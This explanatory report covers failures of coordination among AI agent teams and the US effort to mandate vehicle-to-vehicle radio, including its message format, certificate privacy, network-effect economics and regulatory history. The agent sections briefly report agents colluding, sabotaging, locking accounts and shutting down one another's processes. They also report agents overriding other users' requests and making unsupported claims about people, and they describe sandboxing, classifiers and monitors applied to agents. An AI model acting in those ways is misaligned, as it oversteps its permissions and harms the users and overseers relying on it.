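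If nobody in a group had contributed or punished, each member would have kept 200 tokens. Since contributions can only increase the group's total, the loss must have come from punishment. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that players who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the multiplier was 4 instead of 1.6, contributors got back the full value of each token they put in. Under that multiplier, messages raised contributions to 100%, and payoffs rose slightly.

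### Full inboxes and wrong answers

Agents can also fail after the messages have arrived. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, split the data for 30 computing tasks among teams of 2 to 100 agents. In an easy task, each agent holds some of the numbers and the team must find the largest. In a hard one, the team must put the whole list in order, and every agent has to report the complete result. The teams used one of three channels: direct messages, broadcasts to everyone, or shared files. The average success rates were:

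| Model | Direct messages | Broadcasts | Shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.9% | 40.4% | 31.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 14.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10.5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |

No channel was best for all three models, and switching from the worst to the best raised success rates by at most nine percentage points. Task difficulty and team size mattered far more. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 62% of the time on the easiest group of tasks and 12% on the hardest, and its average success rate fell from 61% with two agents to 18% with 100.

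To check whether the tasks were too hard, Liu and colleagues gave a single agent all the data. On the hardest tasks, with two agents' worth of data, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent succeeded 80% of the time, while a team of two succeeded 41% of the time. With 50 agents' worth of data, the single agent still succeeded 27% of the time, while the team never did.

The agents often organised themselves sensibly. When they had to find the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to one agent, which is the most efficient arrangement. But in about 300 runs that Liu and colleagues examined, 37% included an agent that answered before it had heard from enough others, 30% ended with agents disagreeing, and 29% contained a miscalculation. Some runs had more than one of these faults. One agent on a team of 100 contacted only 28 of the others before answering 208, when the correct result was 114.

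Liu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is reasoning, not communication. This fits CooperBench, where chat did not significantly improve programming agents' success. But answering too early was the most common failure, and a rule could prevent it by rejecting any answer until the agent has heard from everyone. Liu and colleagues recommend formal checkpoints of this kind, though a checkpoint would not correct the agents' arithmetic. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested a similar rule on agents that placed group food orders for simulated users. Blocking an agent from ordering until it had read its messages rescued more failed orders than rerunning them.

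Silo-Bench covers only open-weight models, all of them well behind today's best, but the difficulty persists in later systems. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published experiments on groups of agents, described in 冷眸 (2026), *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*. When the important facts were scattered across a group, the best accuracy was about 85%, lower than that of one agent that had all the facts.

### A thousand agents with one owner

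A company that runs every agent in a team can set their communication channel, rules and checks all at once. Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much this can help. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The agents had to write a proof that a computer could check line by line.

DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab behind the Prove2Me platform, reports that early attempts at the proof failed, with agents losing track of the project and repeating one another's work. Prove2Me gave them a shared map that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on, so any agent could look up which pieces were ready to work on. With it, dozens of agents and one researcher finished the proof in 11 days.

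Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents did the same in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic appointed one agent as lead and the other 999 as helpers. It gave them a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first proof. The agents claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database, and submitted their work to a common code repository.

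The specialised platform turned out to be unnecessary, which could mean that better agents need less infrastructure. But the team still relied on a database, a common store and a fixed hierarchy. The second team also used a different model and had a head start from the first proof, so comparing the two runs cannot separate the effect of the agents' ability from that of their tools.

A program also checked every submission to the proof, so the agents, unlike those in CooperBench, did not have to rely on one another's claims that a piece was finished. Few projects have this advantage. Anthropic applied the same safety controls to all 1,000 agents. Each worked in its own sealed environment without internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. The café owner's agent cannot require any of these checks or controls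 of the wholesaler's agent.

A shared channel can also change what a team chooses to work on. In one of the August experiments, 45 agents sharing a forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. By 冷眸's account, they found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The forum group used about four times as much computation and searched far more code. Within the same core folders, the cost per flaw was about equal, but the two groups had only 12 flaws in common.

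Agents with the same owner do not always work well together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among groups of the company's Claude agents. The agents worked well when they could treat one another as tools, with clear requests and results, but struggled as equals with their own goals and no hierarchy. According to 冷眸, greater ability could make a conflict worse, because agents locked accounts or shut down one another's processes before working out its cause.

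Outside a single company, agents usually meet as equals. Paliskara and colleagues tested how leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba handle this in four simulated settings where several users shared something, such as a budget or a food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. When agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped. Within a company, the owner can appoint the leader, but agents that belong to strangers would first have to agree on one.

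### Rules that nobody could refuse

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the rules and channels for every participant. No firm could sell outside the governed market, and every hunter could send a word. The results show how well a rule works once everyone has it, but not whether rival developers would adopt it or how much it would help if only some of them did.

Partial adoption would weaken some remedies more than others. In theory, one dining philosopher that reaches for the opposite fork first can prevent the circular deadlock, provided all the others keep their usual order. The stag hunt is far more fragile, because a single player that goes after a hare ruins the hunt for the rest. If half of all agents had the channel and groups formed at random, only about 6% of groups of four would consist entirely of agents that could use it.

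Another problem with the governed market is that the firms it is meant to restrain have the most to gain from staying out. Two colluding sellers could move to a market without an Oracle, unless the law required them to use the governed one or buyers refused to trade anywhere else.

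## How does vehicle-to-vehicle communication work, and what was it expected to prevent?

The researchers who tested rules and channels on AI agents could impose them on every participant. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), aimed to do the same for cars in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017). It proposed a radio in every new light vehicle (cars, vans and light pickup trucks) and specified what the radio would have to send.

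### One Basic Safety Message

Each car would broadcast a Basic Safety Message ten times a second to any receiver within at least 300 metres. The message describes the car's position and movement at one moment. The proposal set how accurate each figure had to be:

| Content | Permitted error | Reason or use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 millisecond | Fixes the moment to which the other figures apply |
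| Latitude and longitude | 1.5 m | Half the width of a lane |
| Elevation | 3 m | Separates a car on a bridge from one on the road below |
| Speed | 1 km/h | Predicts where the car will be |
| Heading | 2° above 45 km/h, 3° below | Shows whether two paths cross |
| Acceleration, forwards and sideways | 0.3 m/s² | Shows whether the car is speeding up or slowing down |
| Yaw rate (how fast the car is turning) | 0.5° per second | Predicts a curved path |
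| Steering wheel angle | 5° | Checks the heading |

The message also includes the car's path over roughly the last 300 metres, the curve it will probably follow next, and the state of its lights and indicators. If the driver brakes harder than 0.4 g (four tenths of the acceleration due to gravity) or an airbag inflates, the car adds a flag within a quarter of a second. The message carries a random temporary number so that a receiver can tell which messages came from the same car. It leaves out the owner's name and address and the vehicle's identification number.

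NHTSA chose a range of 300 metres because the warning about overtaking on a two-lane road has to come earliest. Two cars approaching head-on at 60 miles an hour (97 km/h) each cover that distance in 5.6 seconds. No more than one message in ten could be lost at 300 metres, and no message could contain data more than 150 milliseconds old. To avoid transmitting over one another, cars would vary their sending times by a few milliseconds. On a crowded channel, they would send fewer messages or use less power. NHTSA's extreme case was a motorway interchange with about 800 cars in range of one another.

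### Two cars at a blind crossroads

Suppose two cars are approaching a crossroads. Car A is coming from the south at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) and is 60 metres from the point where their paths cross. Car B is coming from the west at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) and is 80 metres from the same point. A building on the corner hides the cars from each other. They are √(60² + 80²) = 100 metres apart, well within radio range.

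When B's message arrives, A's computer checks that the message is genuine and compares B's position, elevation and heading with A's. The paths cross at the same level, so the computer calculates when each car will reach the crossing point. A needs 60 ÷ 15 = 4 seconds and B needs 80 ÷ 20 = 4 seconds, so they are on course to collide.

The cars can crash even if they reach the crossing point at slightly different times. If each is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, it is in the other's way while its centre is within 3.15 metres of that point. Car A is that close for 0.21 seconds before and after it arrives, and car B for 0.16 seconds, so they hit each other if their arrival times differ by less than about 0.37 seconds. In the worst case, the permitted errors in position and speed could change the calculated difference by about 0.3 seconds. A warning system therefore needs a margin for error,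 which means it will sometimes give a warning when the cars would narrowly miss each other.

Suppose A's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The car travels 22.5 metres before the brakes come on and about 19 metres more before it stops. To stop short of B's path, the driver needs the warning about 3 seconds before the predicted crash. With 4 seconds left, the computer can wait for several more messages to confirm the danger.

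The driver would then get an Intersection Movement Assist warning. NHTSA left manufacturers to decide whether to install such warnings, and it considered satellite positioning accurate enough for warnings but not for automatic braking. In its *Consultation Paper on the Regulatory Framework for Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication* (2026), the Indian telecoms regulator TRAI describes some systems that warn the driver and others that slow the vehicle automatically.

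If the corner of the building is 10 metres from each car's path, the drivers can see each other only in the last 1.2 seconds before the collision. Without the radio, A's driver would not have enough time to react. A forward-facing radar might miss B even in those 1.2 seconds. B stays 53° to the left of A's direction of travel, because two cars on a collision course at constant speeds stay at the same angle to each other. NHTSA reported that radars of the time had a field of view of 18° to 56°, which reaches at most 28° to either side.

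### What radio adds and what it misses

V2V works around corners and in bad weather, and it supplies information that no outside sensor can measure directly, such as the position of the steering wheel. If a driver brakes hard several cars ahead, the flag in that car's message can set off a warning before the car directly in front has slowed down.

NHTSA and its research partners developed six types of warning. The table shows how many crashes between light vehicles happened each year in the situations these warnings address, based on police reports from 2010 to 2013. NHTSA could not estimate the effect of two of the warnings, so it grouped the crashes they address with the remainder.

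| Warning | What it warns of | Crashes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Collision Warning | A slower or stopped vehicle ahead | 1,488,000 | 562 |
| Intersection Movement Assist | A vehicle approaching from the side at a junction | 771,000 | 1,871 |
| Left Turn Assist | Oncoming traffic when the driver wants to turn left | 299,000 | 613 |
| Blind Spot/Lane Change Warning | A vehicle in or approaching the next lane | 475,000 | 397 |
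| Do Not Pass Warning, Emergency Electronic Brake Light and all other crashes | Oncoming traffic when overtaking; hard braking ahead | 379,000 | 3,882 |

The first four warnings cover 89% of these crashes but only 47% of the deaths. The table also omits most road deaths. About 33,000 people died on US roads each year in that period, only 7,325 of them in crashes between light vehicles. V2V cannot help a driver who leaves the road and hits a tree, because there is no other vehicle to send a message.

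Debris sends no messages either. If car B had no radio, A's driver would get no warning, just as if the road were clear. To be detected, a pedestrian would have to carry a transmitting device, which TRAI lists as vehicle-to-pedestrian communication. Satellite positioning also gets worse in tunnels, under trees and between tall buildings, where cameras and radar still work. NHTSA therefore regarded vehicle-to-vehicle communication and onboard sensors as complementary and expected manufacturers to combine them.

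### An identifier that does not name the driver

A driver can rely on a warning only if the message behind it came from a real car, so each car would sign its messages digitally. It would use a secret key to compute a code from the message, and receivers would check the code with a matching public key. Receivers would also need a certificate, in which a trusted body states that the key belongs to an approved device.

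If a car signed its messages with a single permanent certificate, anyone with receivers at two junctions could tell that the same car had passed both. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that lets cars prove they are approved without being tracked in this way. Each car has a long-term enrolment certificate, which it never broadcasts and uses only to request other certificates. It signs its safety messages with short-lived pseudonym certificates, which contain no real-world identifier. About every five minutes, the car switches to another pseudonym certificate and changes its temporary number at the same time, since an unchanged number would link the old certificate to the new one.

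The simplest arrangement, used in an early trial, gives each car a separate certificate for every five minutes of the year, or 105,120 a year. Americans spend less than an hour a day commuting on average, so more than 95% of these would go unused, and a three-year supply would need too much storage in the car. Brecht and colleagues propose at least 20 certificates a week, all valid for the whole week. But a car with 20 certificates that switches every five minutes runs out of new ones after 100 minutes of driving, and an eavesdropper can then link some of its trips within that week. A hacker who takes over one car can also use its 20 valid certificates to imitate 20 cars.

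The system divides the work of issuing certificates among separate organisations, so that at least two would have to collude to learn anything useful about a car's movements. A registration authority receives the car's request and passes back the certificates, which it cannot read because the issuer encrypts them for the car. The registration authority mixes together requests from many cars, so the issuer, which can read the certificates, does not know which car will get them. A relay hides the car's network address, which could reveal its location. Two linkage authorities each supply half of a concealed code that goes into every certificate.

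The code makes it possible to exclude a misbehaving car. Suppose a hacked car reports its position as three metres to the left of where it is, so that it seems to be in the oncoming lane. Oncoming cars get false warnings, store the suspicious messages and send encrypted reports to a misbehaviour authority. A linkage authority can tell the misbehaviour authority whether two reports concern the same car, without identifying the car. If the investigation confirms the fault, the registration authority stops giving the car new certificates.

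The car may still hold up to three years' worth of certificates, and a list of them all would be too long to distribute. Each linkage authority therefore keeps a secret seed for the car and derives each week's seed from the previous one:

*s*(*i*) = H(*s*(*i* − 1))

H is a hash function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. To exclude the car, the authorities publish its two seeds for the current week. Other cars can then work out the codes in all its certificates from that week onwards and ignore its messages. They cannot reverse H to calculate earlier seeds, so the car's past trips stay private.

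The scheme can exclude a car but cannot be used to identify who should pay for the damage, because it would enrol cars without recording their owners. An agent identifier meant to show who is liable would have to provide less privacy.

A signature also does not guarantee that a message is true. The Automotive Safety Council, an industry group that commented on NHTSA's plans, pointed out that an attacker could feed false sensor data into a radio, which would then sign it correctly. Brecht and colleagues worried most that false warnings would lead drivers to switch the system off. They reasoned that an attack could not make collisions more likely than they would be without V2V, because the system would only warn drivers. That argument fails if cars act on the messages by themselves. The Automotive Safety Council gave the example of a car swerving off the road to avoid a car that does not exist.

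Distributing the list is also hard. Brecht and colleagues expected each car to have room for at least 10,000 entries, in a fleet of up to 300 million vehicles. *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) still describes it as difficult to distribute such lists on time where many vehicles share the channel.

### What the trials measured

The largest early test ran in Ann Arbor, Michigan, from August 2012 to February 2014. The University of Michigan put radios in about 2,800 cars, trucks and buses that people drove on public streets. Some vehicles could warn their drivers, while others could only transmit. NHTSA reports that devices from different makers exchanged messages successfully and that warnings appeared in the situations they were designed for. It also says the trial tested whether the system worked, "but not necessarily how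 well".

The 18-month trial of 2,800 vehicles was too small to show a fall in crashes. The country has about 250 million cars and 3.4 million crashes a year between light vehicles, so an average car is in one such crash about every 37 years. At that rate, the trial vehicles would have had about 110 such crashes, and V2V could have prevented only the few in which both vehicles had a radio.

The trial exposed practical problems. Radios built to the industry's published standards could not reliably work together because the standards left too much room for interpretation, so the researchers had to write additional rules. Left Turn Assist relied on the driver's turn signal, but many drivers do not signal in a turn-only lane.

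The later Connected Vehicle Pilot Program was meant to use the certificate system itself. Brecht and colleagues planned to test how well the system's algorithms could identify misbehaving cars from other cars' reports. That part of the design was still unfinished.

### Crashes prevented and cost per car

NHTSA estimated that in 2051, with V2V throughout the fleet, the technology would prevent 424,901 to 594,569 crashes and save 955 to 1,321 lives. It would cost $135 to $300 per new vehicle, or $2.2 billion to $5.0 billion a year in total, depending mainly on whether manufacturers needed one radio or two.

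These benefits come from only two warnings, Intersection Movement Assist and Left Turn Assist, which NHTSA chose because on-board sensors could not prevent the same crashes. About 1.07 million crashes a year happened in the situations they address, so the estimate implies that the warnings would prevent roughly 40% to 56% of those crashes. That is a high share for warnings that drivers still have to notice and act on, and the Ann Arbor trial could not test whether they would achieve it.

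Supporters often cited a much higher figure than NHTSA's estimate, which amounts to 8% to 11% of all police-reported crashes and 3% to 4% of road deaths. Brecht and colleagues wrote that V2V could reduce crashes by 80% where no driver was drunk or otherwise impaired, but that figure describes what V2V might achieve with many more applications.

NHTSA's own estimates had also changed. In its 2014 report, it estimated that the same two warnings would prevent 25,000 to 592,000 crashes and save 49 to 1,083 lives a year. The upper figure for crashes was almost the same in the 2017 proposal, but the lower one was seventeen times as high.

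Much of the benefit depended on how quickly the technology spread. NHTSA assumed that the radio would be in half of new light vehicles in model year 2021 and in all of them from 2023. The law would have required only the radio, so adding the warnings would have been voluntary. NHTSA expected manufacturers to add them to 5% of new cars with radios in 2022, 40% in 2025 and all of them in 2028, partly because the warnings are software that costs very little once a car has the radio.

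The cost per car leaves out the value of the radio frequencies, which other services could have used. NHTSA put the loss from reserving one channel for safety messages at $19 billion to $34 billion up to 2050 and asked for comments on the method. Even without that cost, it did not expect total benefits to exceed total costs until between 2029 and 2032, because the first cars with radios would meet few others that had them. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in November 2023 (Federal Register, 2023).

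## Why was a V2X radio worth so little to its first buyers?

A V2V warning needs a radio in both cars. Suppose a share *p* of all cars has one and the equipped cars are spread evenly through traffic. When two cars meet, the probability that both have a radio is *p*². In ITS Digest's *Performance-Based Standards Needed for V2V Communication*, ITS America, a transport technology association, uses the same square to measure V2V's usefulness. A radio owner needs only the other car to have one, so the radio can help in a share *p* of the owner's encounters.

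Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, only has to be in the car behind to stop it from hitting the one in front. It therefore covers a share *p* of all such encounters, and every one of its owner's encounters that its sensors can detect.

| Share of cars equipped | V2V: all encounters | V2V: an owner's encounters | On-board: all encounters it can sense | On-board: an owner's encounters it can sense |
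|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 81% | 90% | 90% | 100% |

The on-board columns leave out whatever the sensors cannot detect. At the blind crossroads, where radar never works, a radio that works in 1% of encounters is still more useful. But the earliest radios add the least coverage. Raising the share of equipped cars from 1% to 2% adds 0.03 percentage points to V2V's coverage of all encounters, while raising it from 90% to 91% adds 1.81.

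### What the first owner pays for

NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2016), the cost-benefit study behind the proposed mandate, put the benefit of full adoption at $54.7 billion to $74.0 billion a year, counting avoided deaths, injuries, damage and congestion. That is roughly $180 to $240 a year per car in a fleet of about 305 million vehicles. If a share *p* of cars have the radio, an owner gets that share of the benefit, so at 1% penetration the radio is worth about $2 a year. Each equipped car would cost $249 to $351 more to build. Even at the lower cost, the owner would need over a century to recover the money.

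The buyer also gets only half the benefit of each new radio, because in encounters with other equipped cars it protects the people in those cars too, who pay nothing extra for it. A buyer who considers only their own half will turn down some radios whose total benefit exceeds their cost.

NHTSA's forecast assumed that manufacturers would put no warnings in the first year's cars, so the owners would pay for radios that only helped other drivers. For later cars, NHTSA had to decide which model year should get the credit when an old car and a new one avoid a crash, and it used two methods, called "free-rider" and "no free-rider". It estimated that cars built in 2025 would prevent between 20,094 and 82,461 crashes over their lifetimes, with future crashes discounted at 3% a year. The assumed effectiveness of the warnings varied by a factor of 1.7 at most, so most of this fourfold gap comes from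 the two ways of dividing the credit.

### How long it takes to replace a fleet

The share of equipped cars rises slowly even if every new car has a radio, because old cars stay on the road. According to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025), the United States has 289 million light vehicles and registers just over 16 million new ones a year. At that rate, replacing the whole fleet takes about 18 years. If every car lasts exactly that long, the equipped share *p* after *t* years is *t*/18. V2V covers half of all encounters when *p*² = 0.5, or *p* = 71%, which takes about 13 years.

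This is optimistic. If every car lasted 18 years, the average age would be 9, but it is 12.8, so many last much longer. At the other extreme, if cars were equally likely to be scrapped at any age, passing one half would take about 22 years.

NHTSA calculated from historical vehicle survival rates and its proposed phase-in that the radio would reach 69.8% of vehicles in year 13 and 73.9% in year 14, so *p*² would pass one half in year 14. For cars that also had the warnings, *p*² would not pass one half until year 18. These dates may be too early, because NHTSA projected a fleet of only 249 million for 2025, and a larger fleet with similar sales takes longer to replace.

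Voluntary fitting is much worse. If only a share *s* of new cars gets a radio, the equipped share can never exceed *s*, however long everyone waits. With the same 18-year vehicle life:

| Share of new cars with a radio | Encounters covered after 10 years | Most encounters ever covered | Time to cover half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31% | 100% | 13 years |
| 80% | 20% | 64% | 16 years |
| 50% | 8% | 25% | Never |
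| 10% | 0.3% | 1% | Never |
| 5% | 0.08% | 0.25% | Never |

V2V could never cover half of encounters unless at least 71% of new cars had radios. Offering radios as an optional extra on expensive models would fall far short of that share.

The benefits would build up just as slowly. By NHTSA's lower estimate, V2V would achieve about 2% of its eventual yearly crash reduction in year 5, 24% in year 10 and 80% in year 20. In year 5, it would cost the country $3.7 billion to $4.8 billion and bring benefits of $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion. In year 10, the benefits would be almost four times the costs.

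During that time, other technology can start preventing the same crashes. NHTSA worked through two scenarios in which self-driving cars gradually eliminate the crashes V2V was meant to prevent, with half of them gone by 2041 in one scenario and by 2046 in the other. The agency stressed that these were illustrations, not predictions, and that they probably overstated the effect.

### Critical mass

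When a product's value depends on how many people use it, economists call this a network effect. Jeffrey Rohlfs of Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, analysed the effect in 1974 while considering how to launch a video calling service. Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook*, introduces and reprints the paper.

In Rohlfs's main example, people differ in how much they would pay for the service if everyone had it, from 0 to 100, in equal numbers at each level. If only a share *p* has it, each person values it at *p* times that amount. At a price *c*, the people who want it are those whose full value is at least *c*/*p*. The number of users is stable only if the share who want the service equals the share who have it, which gives

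100*p*(1 − *p*) = *c*

At a price of 16, this equation has two solutions, with either 20% or 80% of people having the service. If 25% have it, 36% want it, and once they have joined, 56% want it, and so on up to 80%. If 15% have it, nobody thinks it is worth the price and everyone leaves. The lower solution, 20%, is the critical mass that the service must exceed to grow by itself instead of shrinking to nothing. Zero users is always a stable outcome, because nobody wants to be the only person with a videophone.

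Above a price of 25, the only stable outcome is that nobody has the service, even though most people might gladly pay if everyone else did. If everyone has it at a price of 30, the 30% who value it least leave, which makes it less useful to the rest. The share who have it then falls from 70% to 57%, 48%, 37%, 19% and finally zero.

Rohlfs's customers rented their equipment and could cancel, but a V2X radio lasts as long as the car, so its buyer has to guess how many other cars will have one over the next decade. Such guesses are central to the model in Katz and Shapiro (1985), *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*. A buyer pays for the product's own value plus the value of the network they expect, and in equilibrium the expectations come true. If rival products are incompatible, several outcomes can be self-fulfilling. For example, if everyone expects one seller to dominate,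 that seller can charge more and does dominate.

If all the products are compatible, Katz and Shapiro find only one equilibrium, and it has positive sales, whereas for Rohlfs zero sales are always possible. The results differ because Katz and Shapiro assume some buyers would pay for the product even if nobody else had it. A radio that only exchanges messages with other cars has no such buyers, so if everyone expects that nobody will fit one, they can turn out to be right.

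### Why carmakers wait

A similar calculation for carmakers uses NHTSA's figures and the 18-year fleet. If every new car had a radio, the first owners would each gain about $550 to $740 over ten years, more than the radio cost. If ten companies each made a tenth of new cars and only one fitted radios, its customers would each gain $55 to $74 from a radio that cost at least $249. The radio would pay for itself only if the makers of roughly one third to two thirds of new cars all fitted it.

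The true threshold is probably higher. The calculation ignores interest, assumes the warnings work from the first year, and counts savings, such as lower congestion, that a car buyer would hardly pay for. It also relies on NHTSA's estimates of how well the warnings work, which came from computer simulations.

So all ten companies could be right to want radios in every car and to avoid installing them first. When it began work on a mandate, NHTSA (2014) similarly concluded that no single manufacturer would have a reason to build cars with radios if no other cars had them, and it expected "likely market failure" without a legal requirement.

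The situation resembles the stag hunt, where one word was enough to get AI agents to cooperate. But the agents chose at the same moment and learned the result immediately. Carmakers would have to spend hundreds of dollars per car for a decade before they knew whether the others had kept their promises, and a company that dropped out would save the money at once.

*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) explains why gradual change is particularly hard. When many people already use an old technology and the move to a new one takes time, the first to switch bear most of the burden of incompatibility. This can produce "excess inertia", in which users stay with the old technology although switching would be better overall. Here the old technology is a car without a radio, and the first people to buy a radio have nobody to communicate with.

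Network effects can also speed up adoption. Farrell and Saloner describe "excess momentum", where users move to a new standard too readily and strand those who bought the old one. Katz and Shapiro (1992) give conditions under which buyers rush into a new, incompatible technology.

V2X also faced that risk, because it has two incompatible radio technologies. DSRC derives from Wi-Fi and C-V2X from mobile phone standards. If 90% of cars had radios, split evenly between the two technologies, two cars could communicate in 40.5% of encounters (2 × 0.45²) instead of 81%. An early buyer could also end up with the technology that everyone else abandoned. Companies won't necessarily prevent this, since in Katz and Shapiro's earlier model, firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would make society better off.

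### A junction without traffic lights

Some uses of radio need far more than two equipped cars. In 2008 the computer scientists Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone proposed replacing traffic lights with a program, called the intersection manager, that takes reservations. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) describes how it works. As a car approaches, its software requests the space it needs to cross at a particular time. The manager confirms the request unless another car has already reserved any part of that space for the same moment. Cars from different directions can then cross through gaps in one another's paths without waiting for a green light.

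Dresner and Stone tested the idea in simulation. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) reports that, with balanced traffic, it drastically reduced delays compared with traffic lights if all vehicles were autonomous. That condition is demanding, because a car without the system cannot book a slot, and its driver may enter a space that the manager has reserved for another car.

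Suppose ten cars approach the junction at about the same time, and the manager can do without lights only if all ten take part. The probability that all ten will is *p*¹⁰, which is 0.1% when half of all cars are equipped, 35% when 90% are and 90% when 99% are. It passes 50% only when about 93% of cars are equipped, compared with 71% for a warning between two cars. The junction could keep its lights for ordinary cars and let equipped cars book the remaining gaps, but ordinary cars would still have to wait at red lights, and their queues would hold up the equipped cars behind them.

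### Ways past the threshold

A mandate solves the problem of going first because no company can wait for the others. It needs a regulator with the authority to impose it, agreement on one kind of radio (or several that work together), and political support that lasts through the years when costs exceed benefits. The United States proposed a mandate and later dropped it. A mandate for new cars does nothing about old ones, so equipping the fleet would still take 13 years or more.

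Subsidies can reach old cars as well. Adding radios to all 289 million US vehicles would cost about $72 billion to $101 billion at the price of factory-fitted ones. By NHTSA's estimate of the benefits, that would pay for itself in one to two years. But adding a radio to an old car would probably cost more and work less well, because the radio also needs data from the car, such as the steering wheel angle. ITS America expected add-on devices to help fill the gap left by older cars, but as a result of a mandate for new ones.

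Whoever pays for a new service has to pay enough to get it past the critical mass. Rohlfs considered giving the service free to a selected group and warned that "half measures are worse than useless", because a service that stops short of the critical mass loses its users again. His alternative was a low price that rises as the service grows. He also noted that a service can start with small groups whose members mainly want to reach one another. The telephone began largely with private lines, and Facebook started at universities. V2V could start in one town, as it did in the Ann Arbor trial, but drivers do not choose whom they meet at a crossroads, and an equipped car that leaves town soon meets mostly cars without V2V.

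A dominant company can sometimes lead the market. In *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988), this means that one firm makes an irreversible choice and the others follow without negotiating. The firm must be large enough to be worth following, and the others must adopt a compatible product. If nobody followed, a carmaker that sold 30% of all new cars and fitted a radio in each would eventually cover only 9% of encounters.

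The remaining way is to make the radio useful even to the only driver who has one. Rohlfs mentioned equipment with other uses as an exception to his model, and in Katz and Shapiro's model there will be some sales if some people would buy the product even when nobody else had it. A radio that also received the timing of traffic lights or warnings of roadworks would help its first owner wherever the roads had transmitters. Road authorities would then face the carmakers' problem in reverse, paying for transmitters when hardly any cars could receive their signals. But they could begin with a few dangerous junctions, and each transmitter would serve every equipped car that passed.

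## Why did the United States never require V2X?

A legal requirement would have spared carmakers the risk of going first, but no single agency could create one. NHTSA could require a radio in every new car, while the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages non-federal use of radio spectrum, decided which frequencies and technology that radio could use. NHTSA could not write a lasting rule without a settled frequency band, and the FCC had little reason to protect a band for radios that hardly anyone was installing.

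### A reserved band with few users

In 1998 Congress passed a transport law requiring the FCC to consider the spectrum needs of connected vehicles. A year later the FCC reserved 75 MHz for them, from 5.850 to 5.925 GHz, known as the 5.9 GHz band. Its rules of December 2003 allowed only DSRC, a technology derived from Wi-Fi, in that band. According to the FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024), roadside transmitters needed a licence, car radios did not need individual licences, and messages about immediate danger to life had priority over all others.

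Carmakers had a radio band for V2X before they had a product to use it. The engineering association IEEE did not publish the DSRC radio standard until 2010, and the Ann Arbor trial later showed that the standards were too loose.

Demand for Wi-Fi grew much faster. Wi-Fi needs wide channels to run fast, and its newer versions can use channels 160 MHz wide. The unlicensed band just below 5.9 GHz, which anyone may use with approved equipment, was only 125 MHz wide. Adding the lowest 45 MHz of the vehicle band would bring it to 170 MHz, enough for one 160 MHz channel.

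In 2012 Congress ordered a study of whether unlicensed devices could share the 5.9 GHz band, and in 2013 the FCC proposed to let them. Cable and technology companies pressed for sharing, and senators from both parties introduced a bill to support it in 2014. By 2016 the FCC was asking for comments on two ways of sharing. Wi-Fi devices could listen for car radios and leave the channel when they detected one, or the safety messages could move to the top 30 MHz and Wi-Fi could share the rest. Carmakers objected that a router that failed to detect a car could block a warning. With these proposals open, a company considering DSRC could no longer be sure that the band would stay the same for the life of the car.

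### Over two years to write a proposal, almost seven to drop it

NHTSA began work on its mandate in the middle of this dispute. In August 2014 it published an advance notice, which asks for information before an agency drafts a rule, and on 12 January 2017 it published the full proposal. The proposal would have let manufacturers use a radio other than DSRC only if it could exchange messages with DSRC radios. NHTSA also asked what would happen to V2V if the FCC opened the band to unlicensed devices.

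NHTSA received 492 comments, which it later summarised in the Federal Register. More than 100 came from organisations, including carmakers, suppliers, wireless companies and state governments. Most of these broadly supported a mandate but disagreed about technical details. More than 350 came from private citizens, most of whom worried about hacking, privacy or electromagnetic hypersensitivity, a condition in which people attribute symptoms to weak radio signals. About 20 automotive organisations also commented on the spectrum, and they generally agreed that NHTSA would have to revisit the mandate if the rules for the band changed.

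Donald Trump became president eight days after NHTSA published the proposal. On 30 January he ordered agencies to pick two regulations to repeal for every new one and to offset the new one's cost. The V2V mandate would have cost billions of dollars a year, which would have been hard to offset. But the order cannot be the whole explanation, because NHTSA never gave it as a reason for dropping the mandate and still did not act after President Biden revoked it in January 2021. The proposal remained pending for almost seven years under presidents of both parties.

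### Two radios that cannot understand each other

Meanwhile, the choice of radio, which NHTSA had treated as nearly settled, became an open question again. According to *V2X the opportunity is now*, a white paper by the mobile operator Verizon, the phone industry finished the C-V2X specification early in 2017, around the time of NHTSA's proposal.

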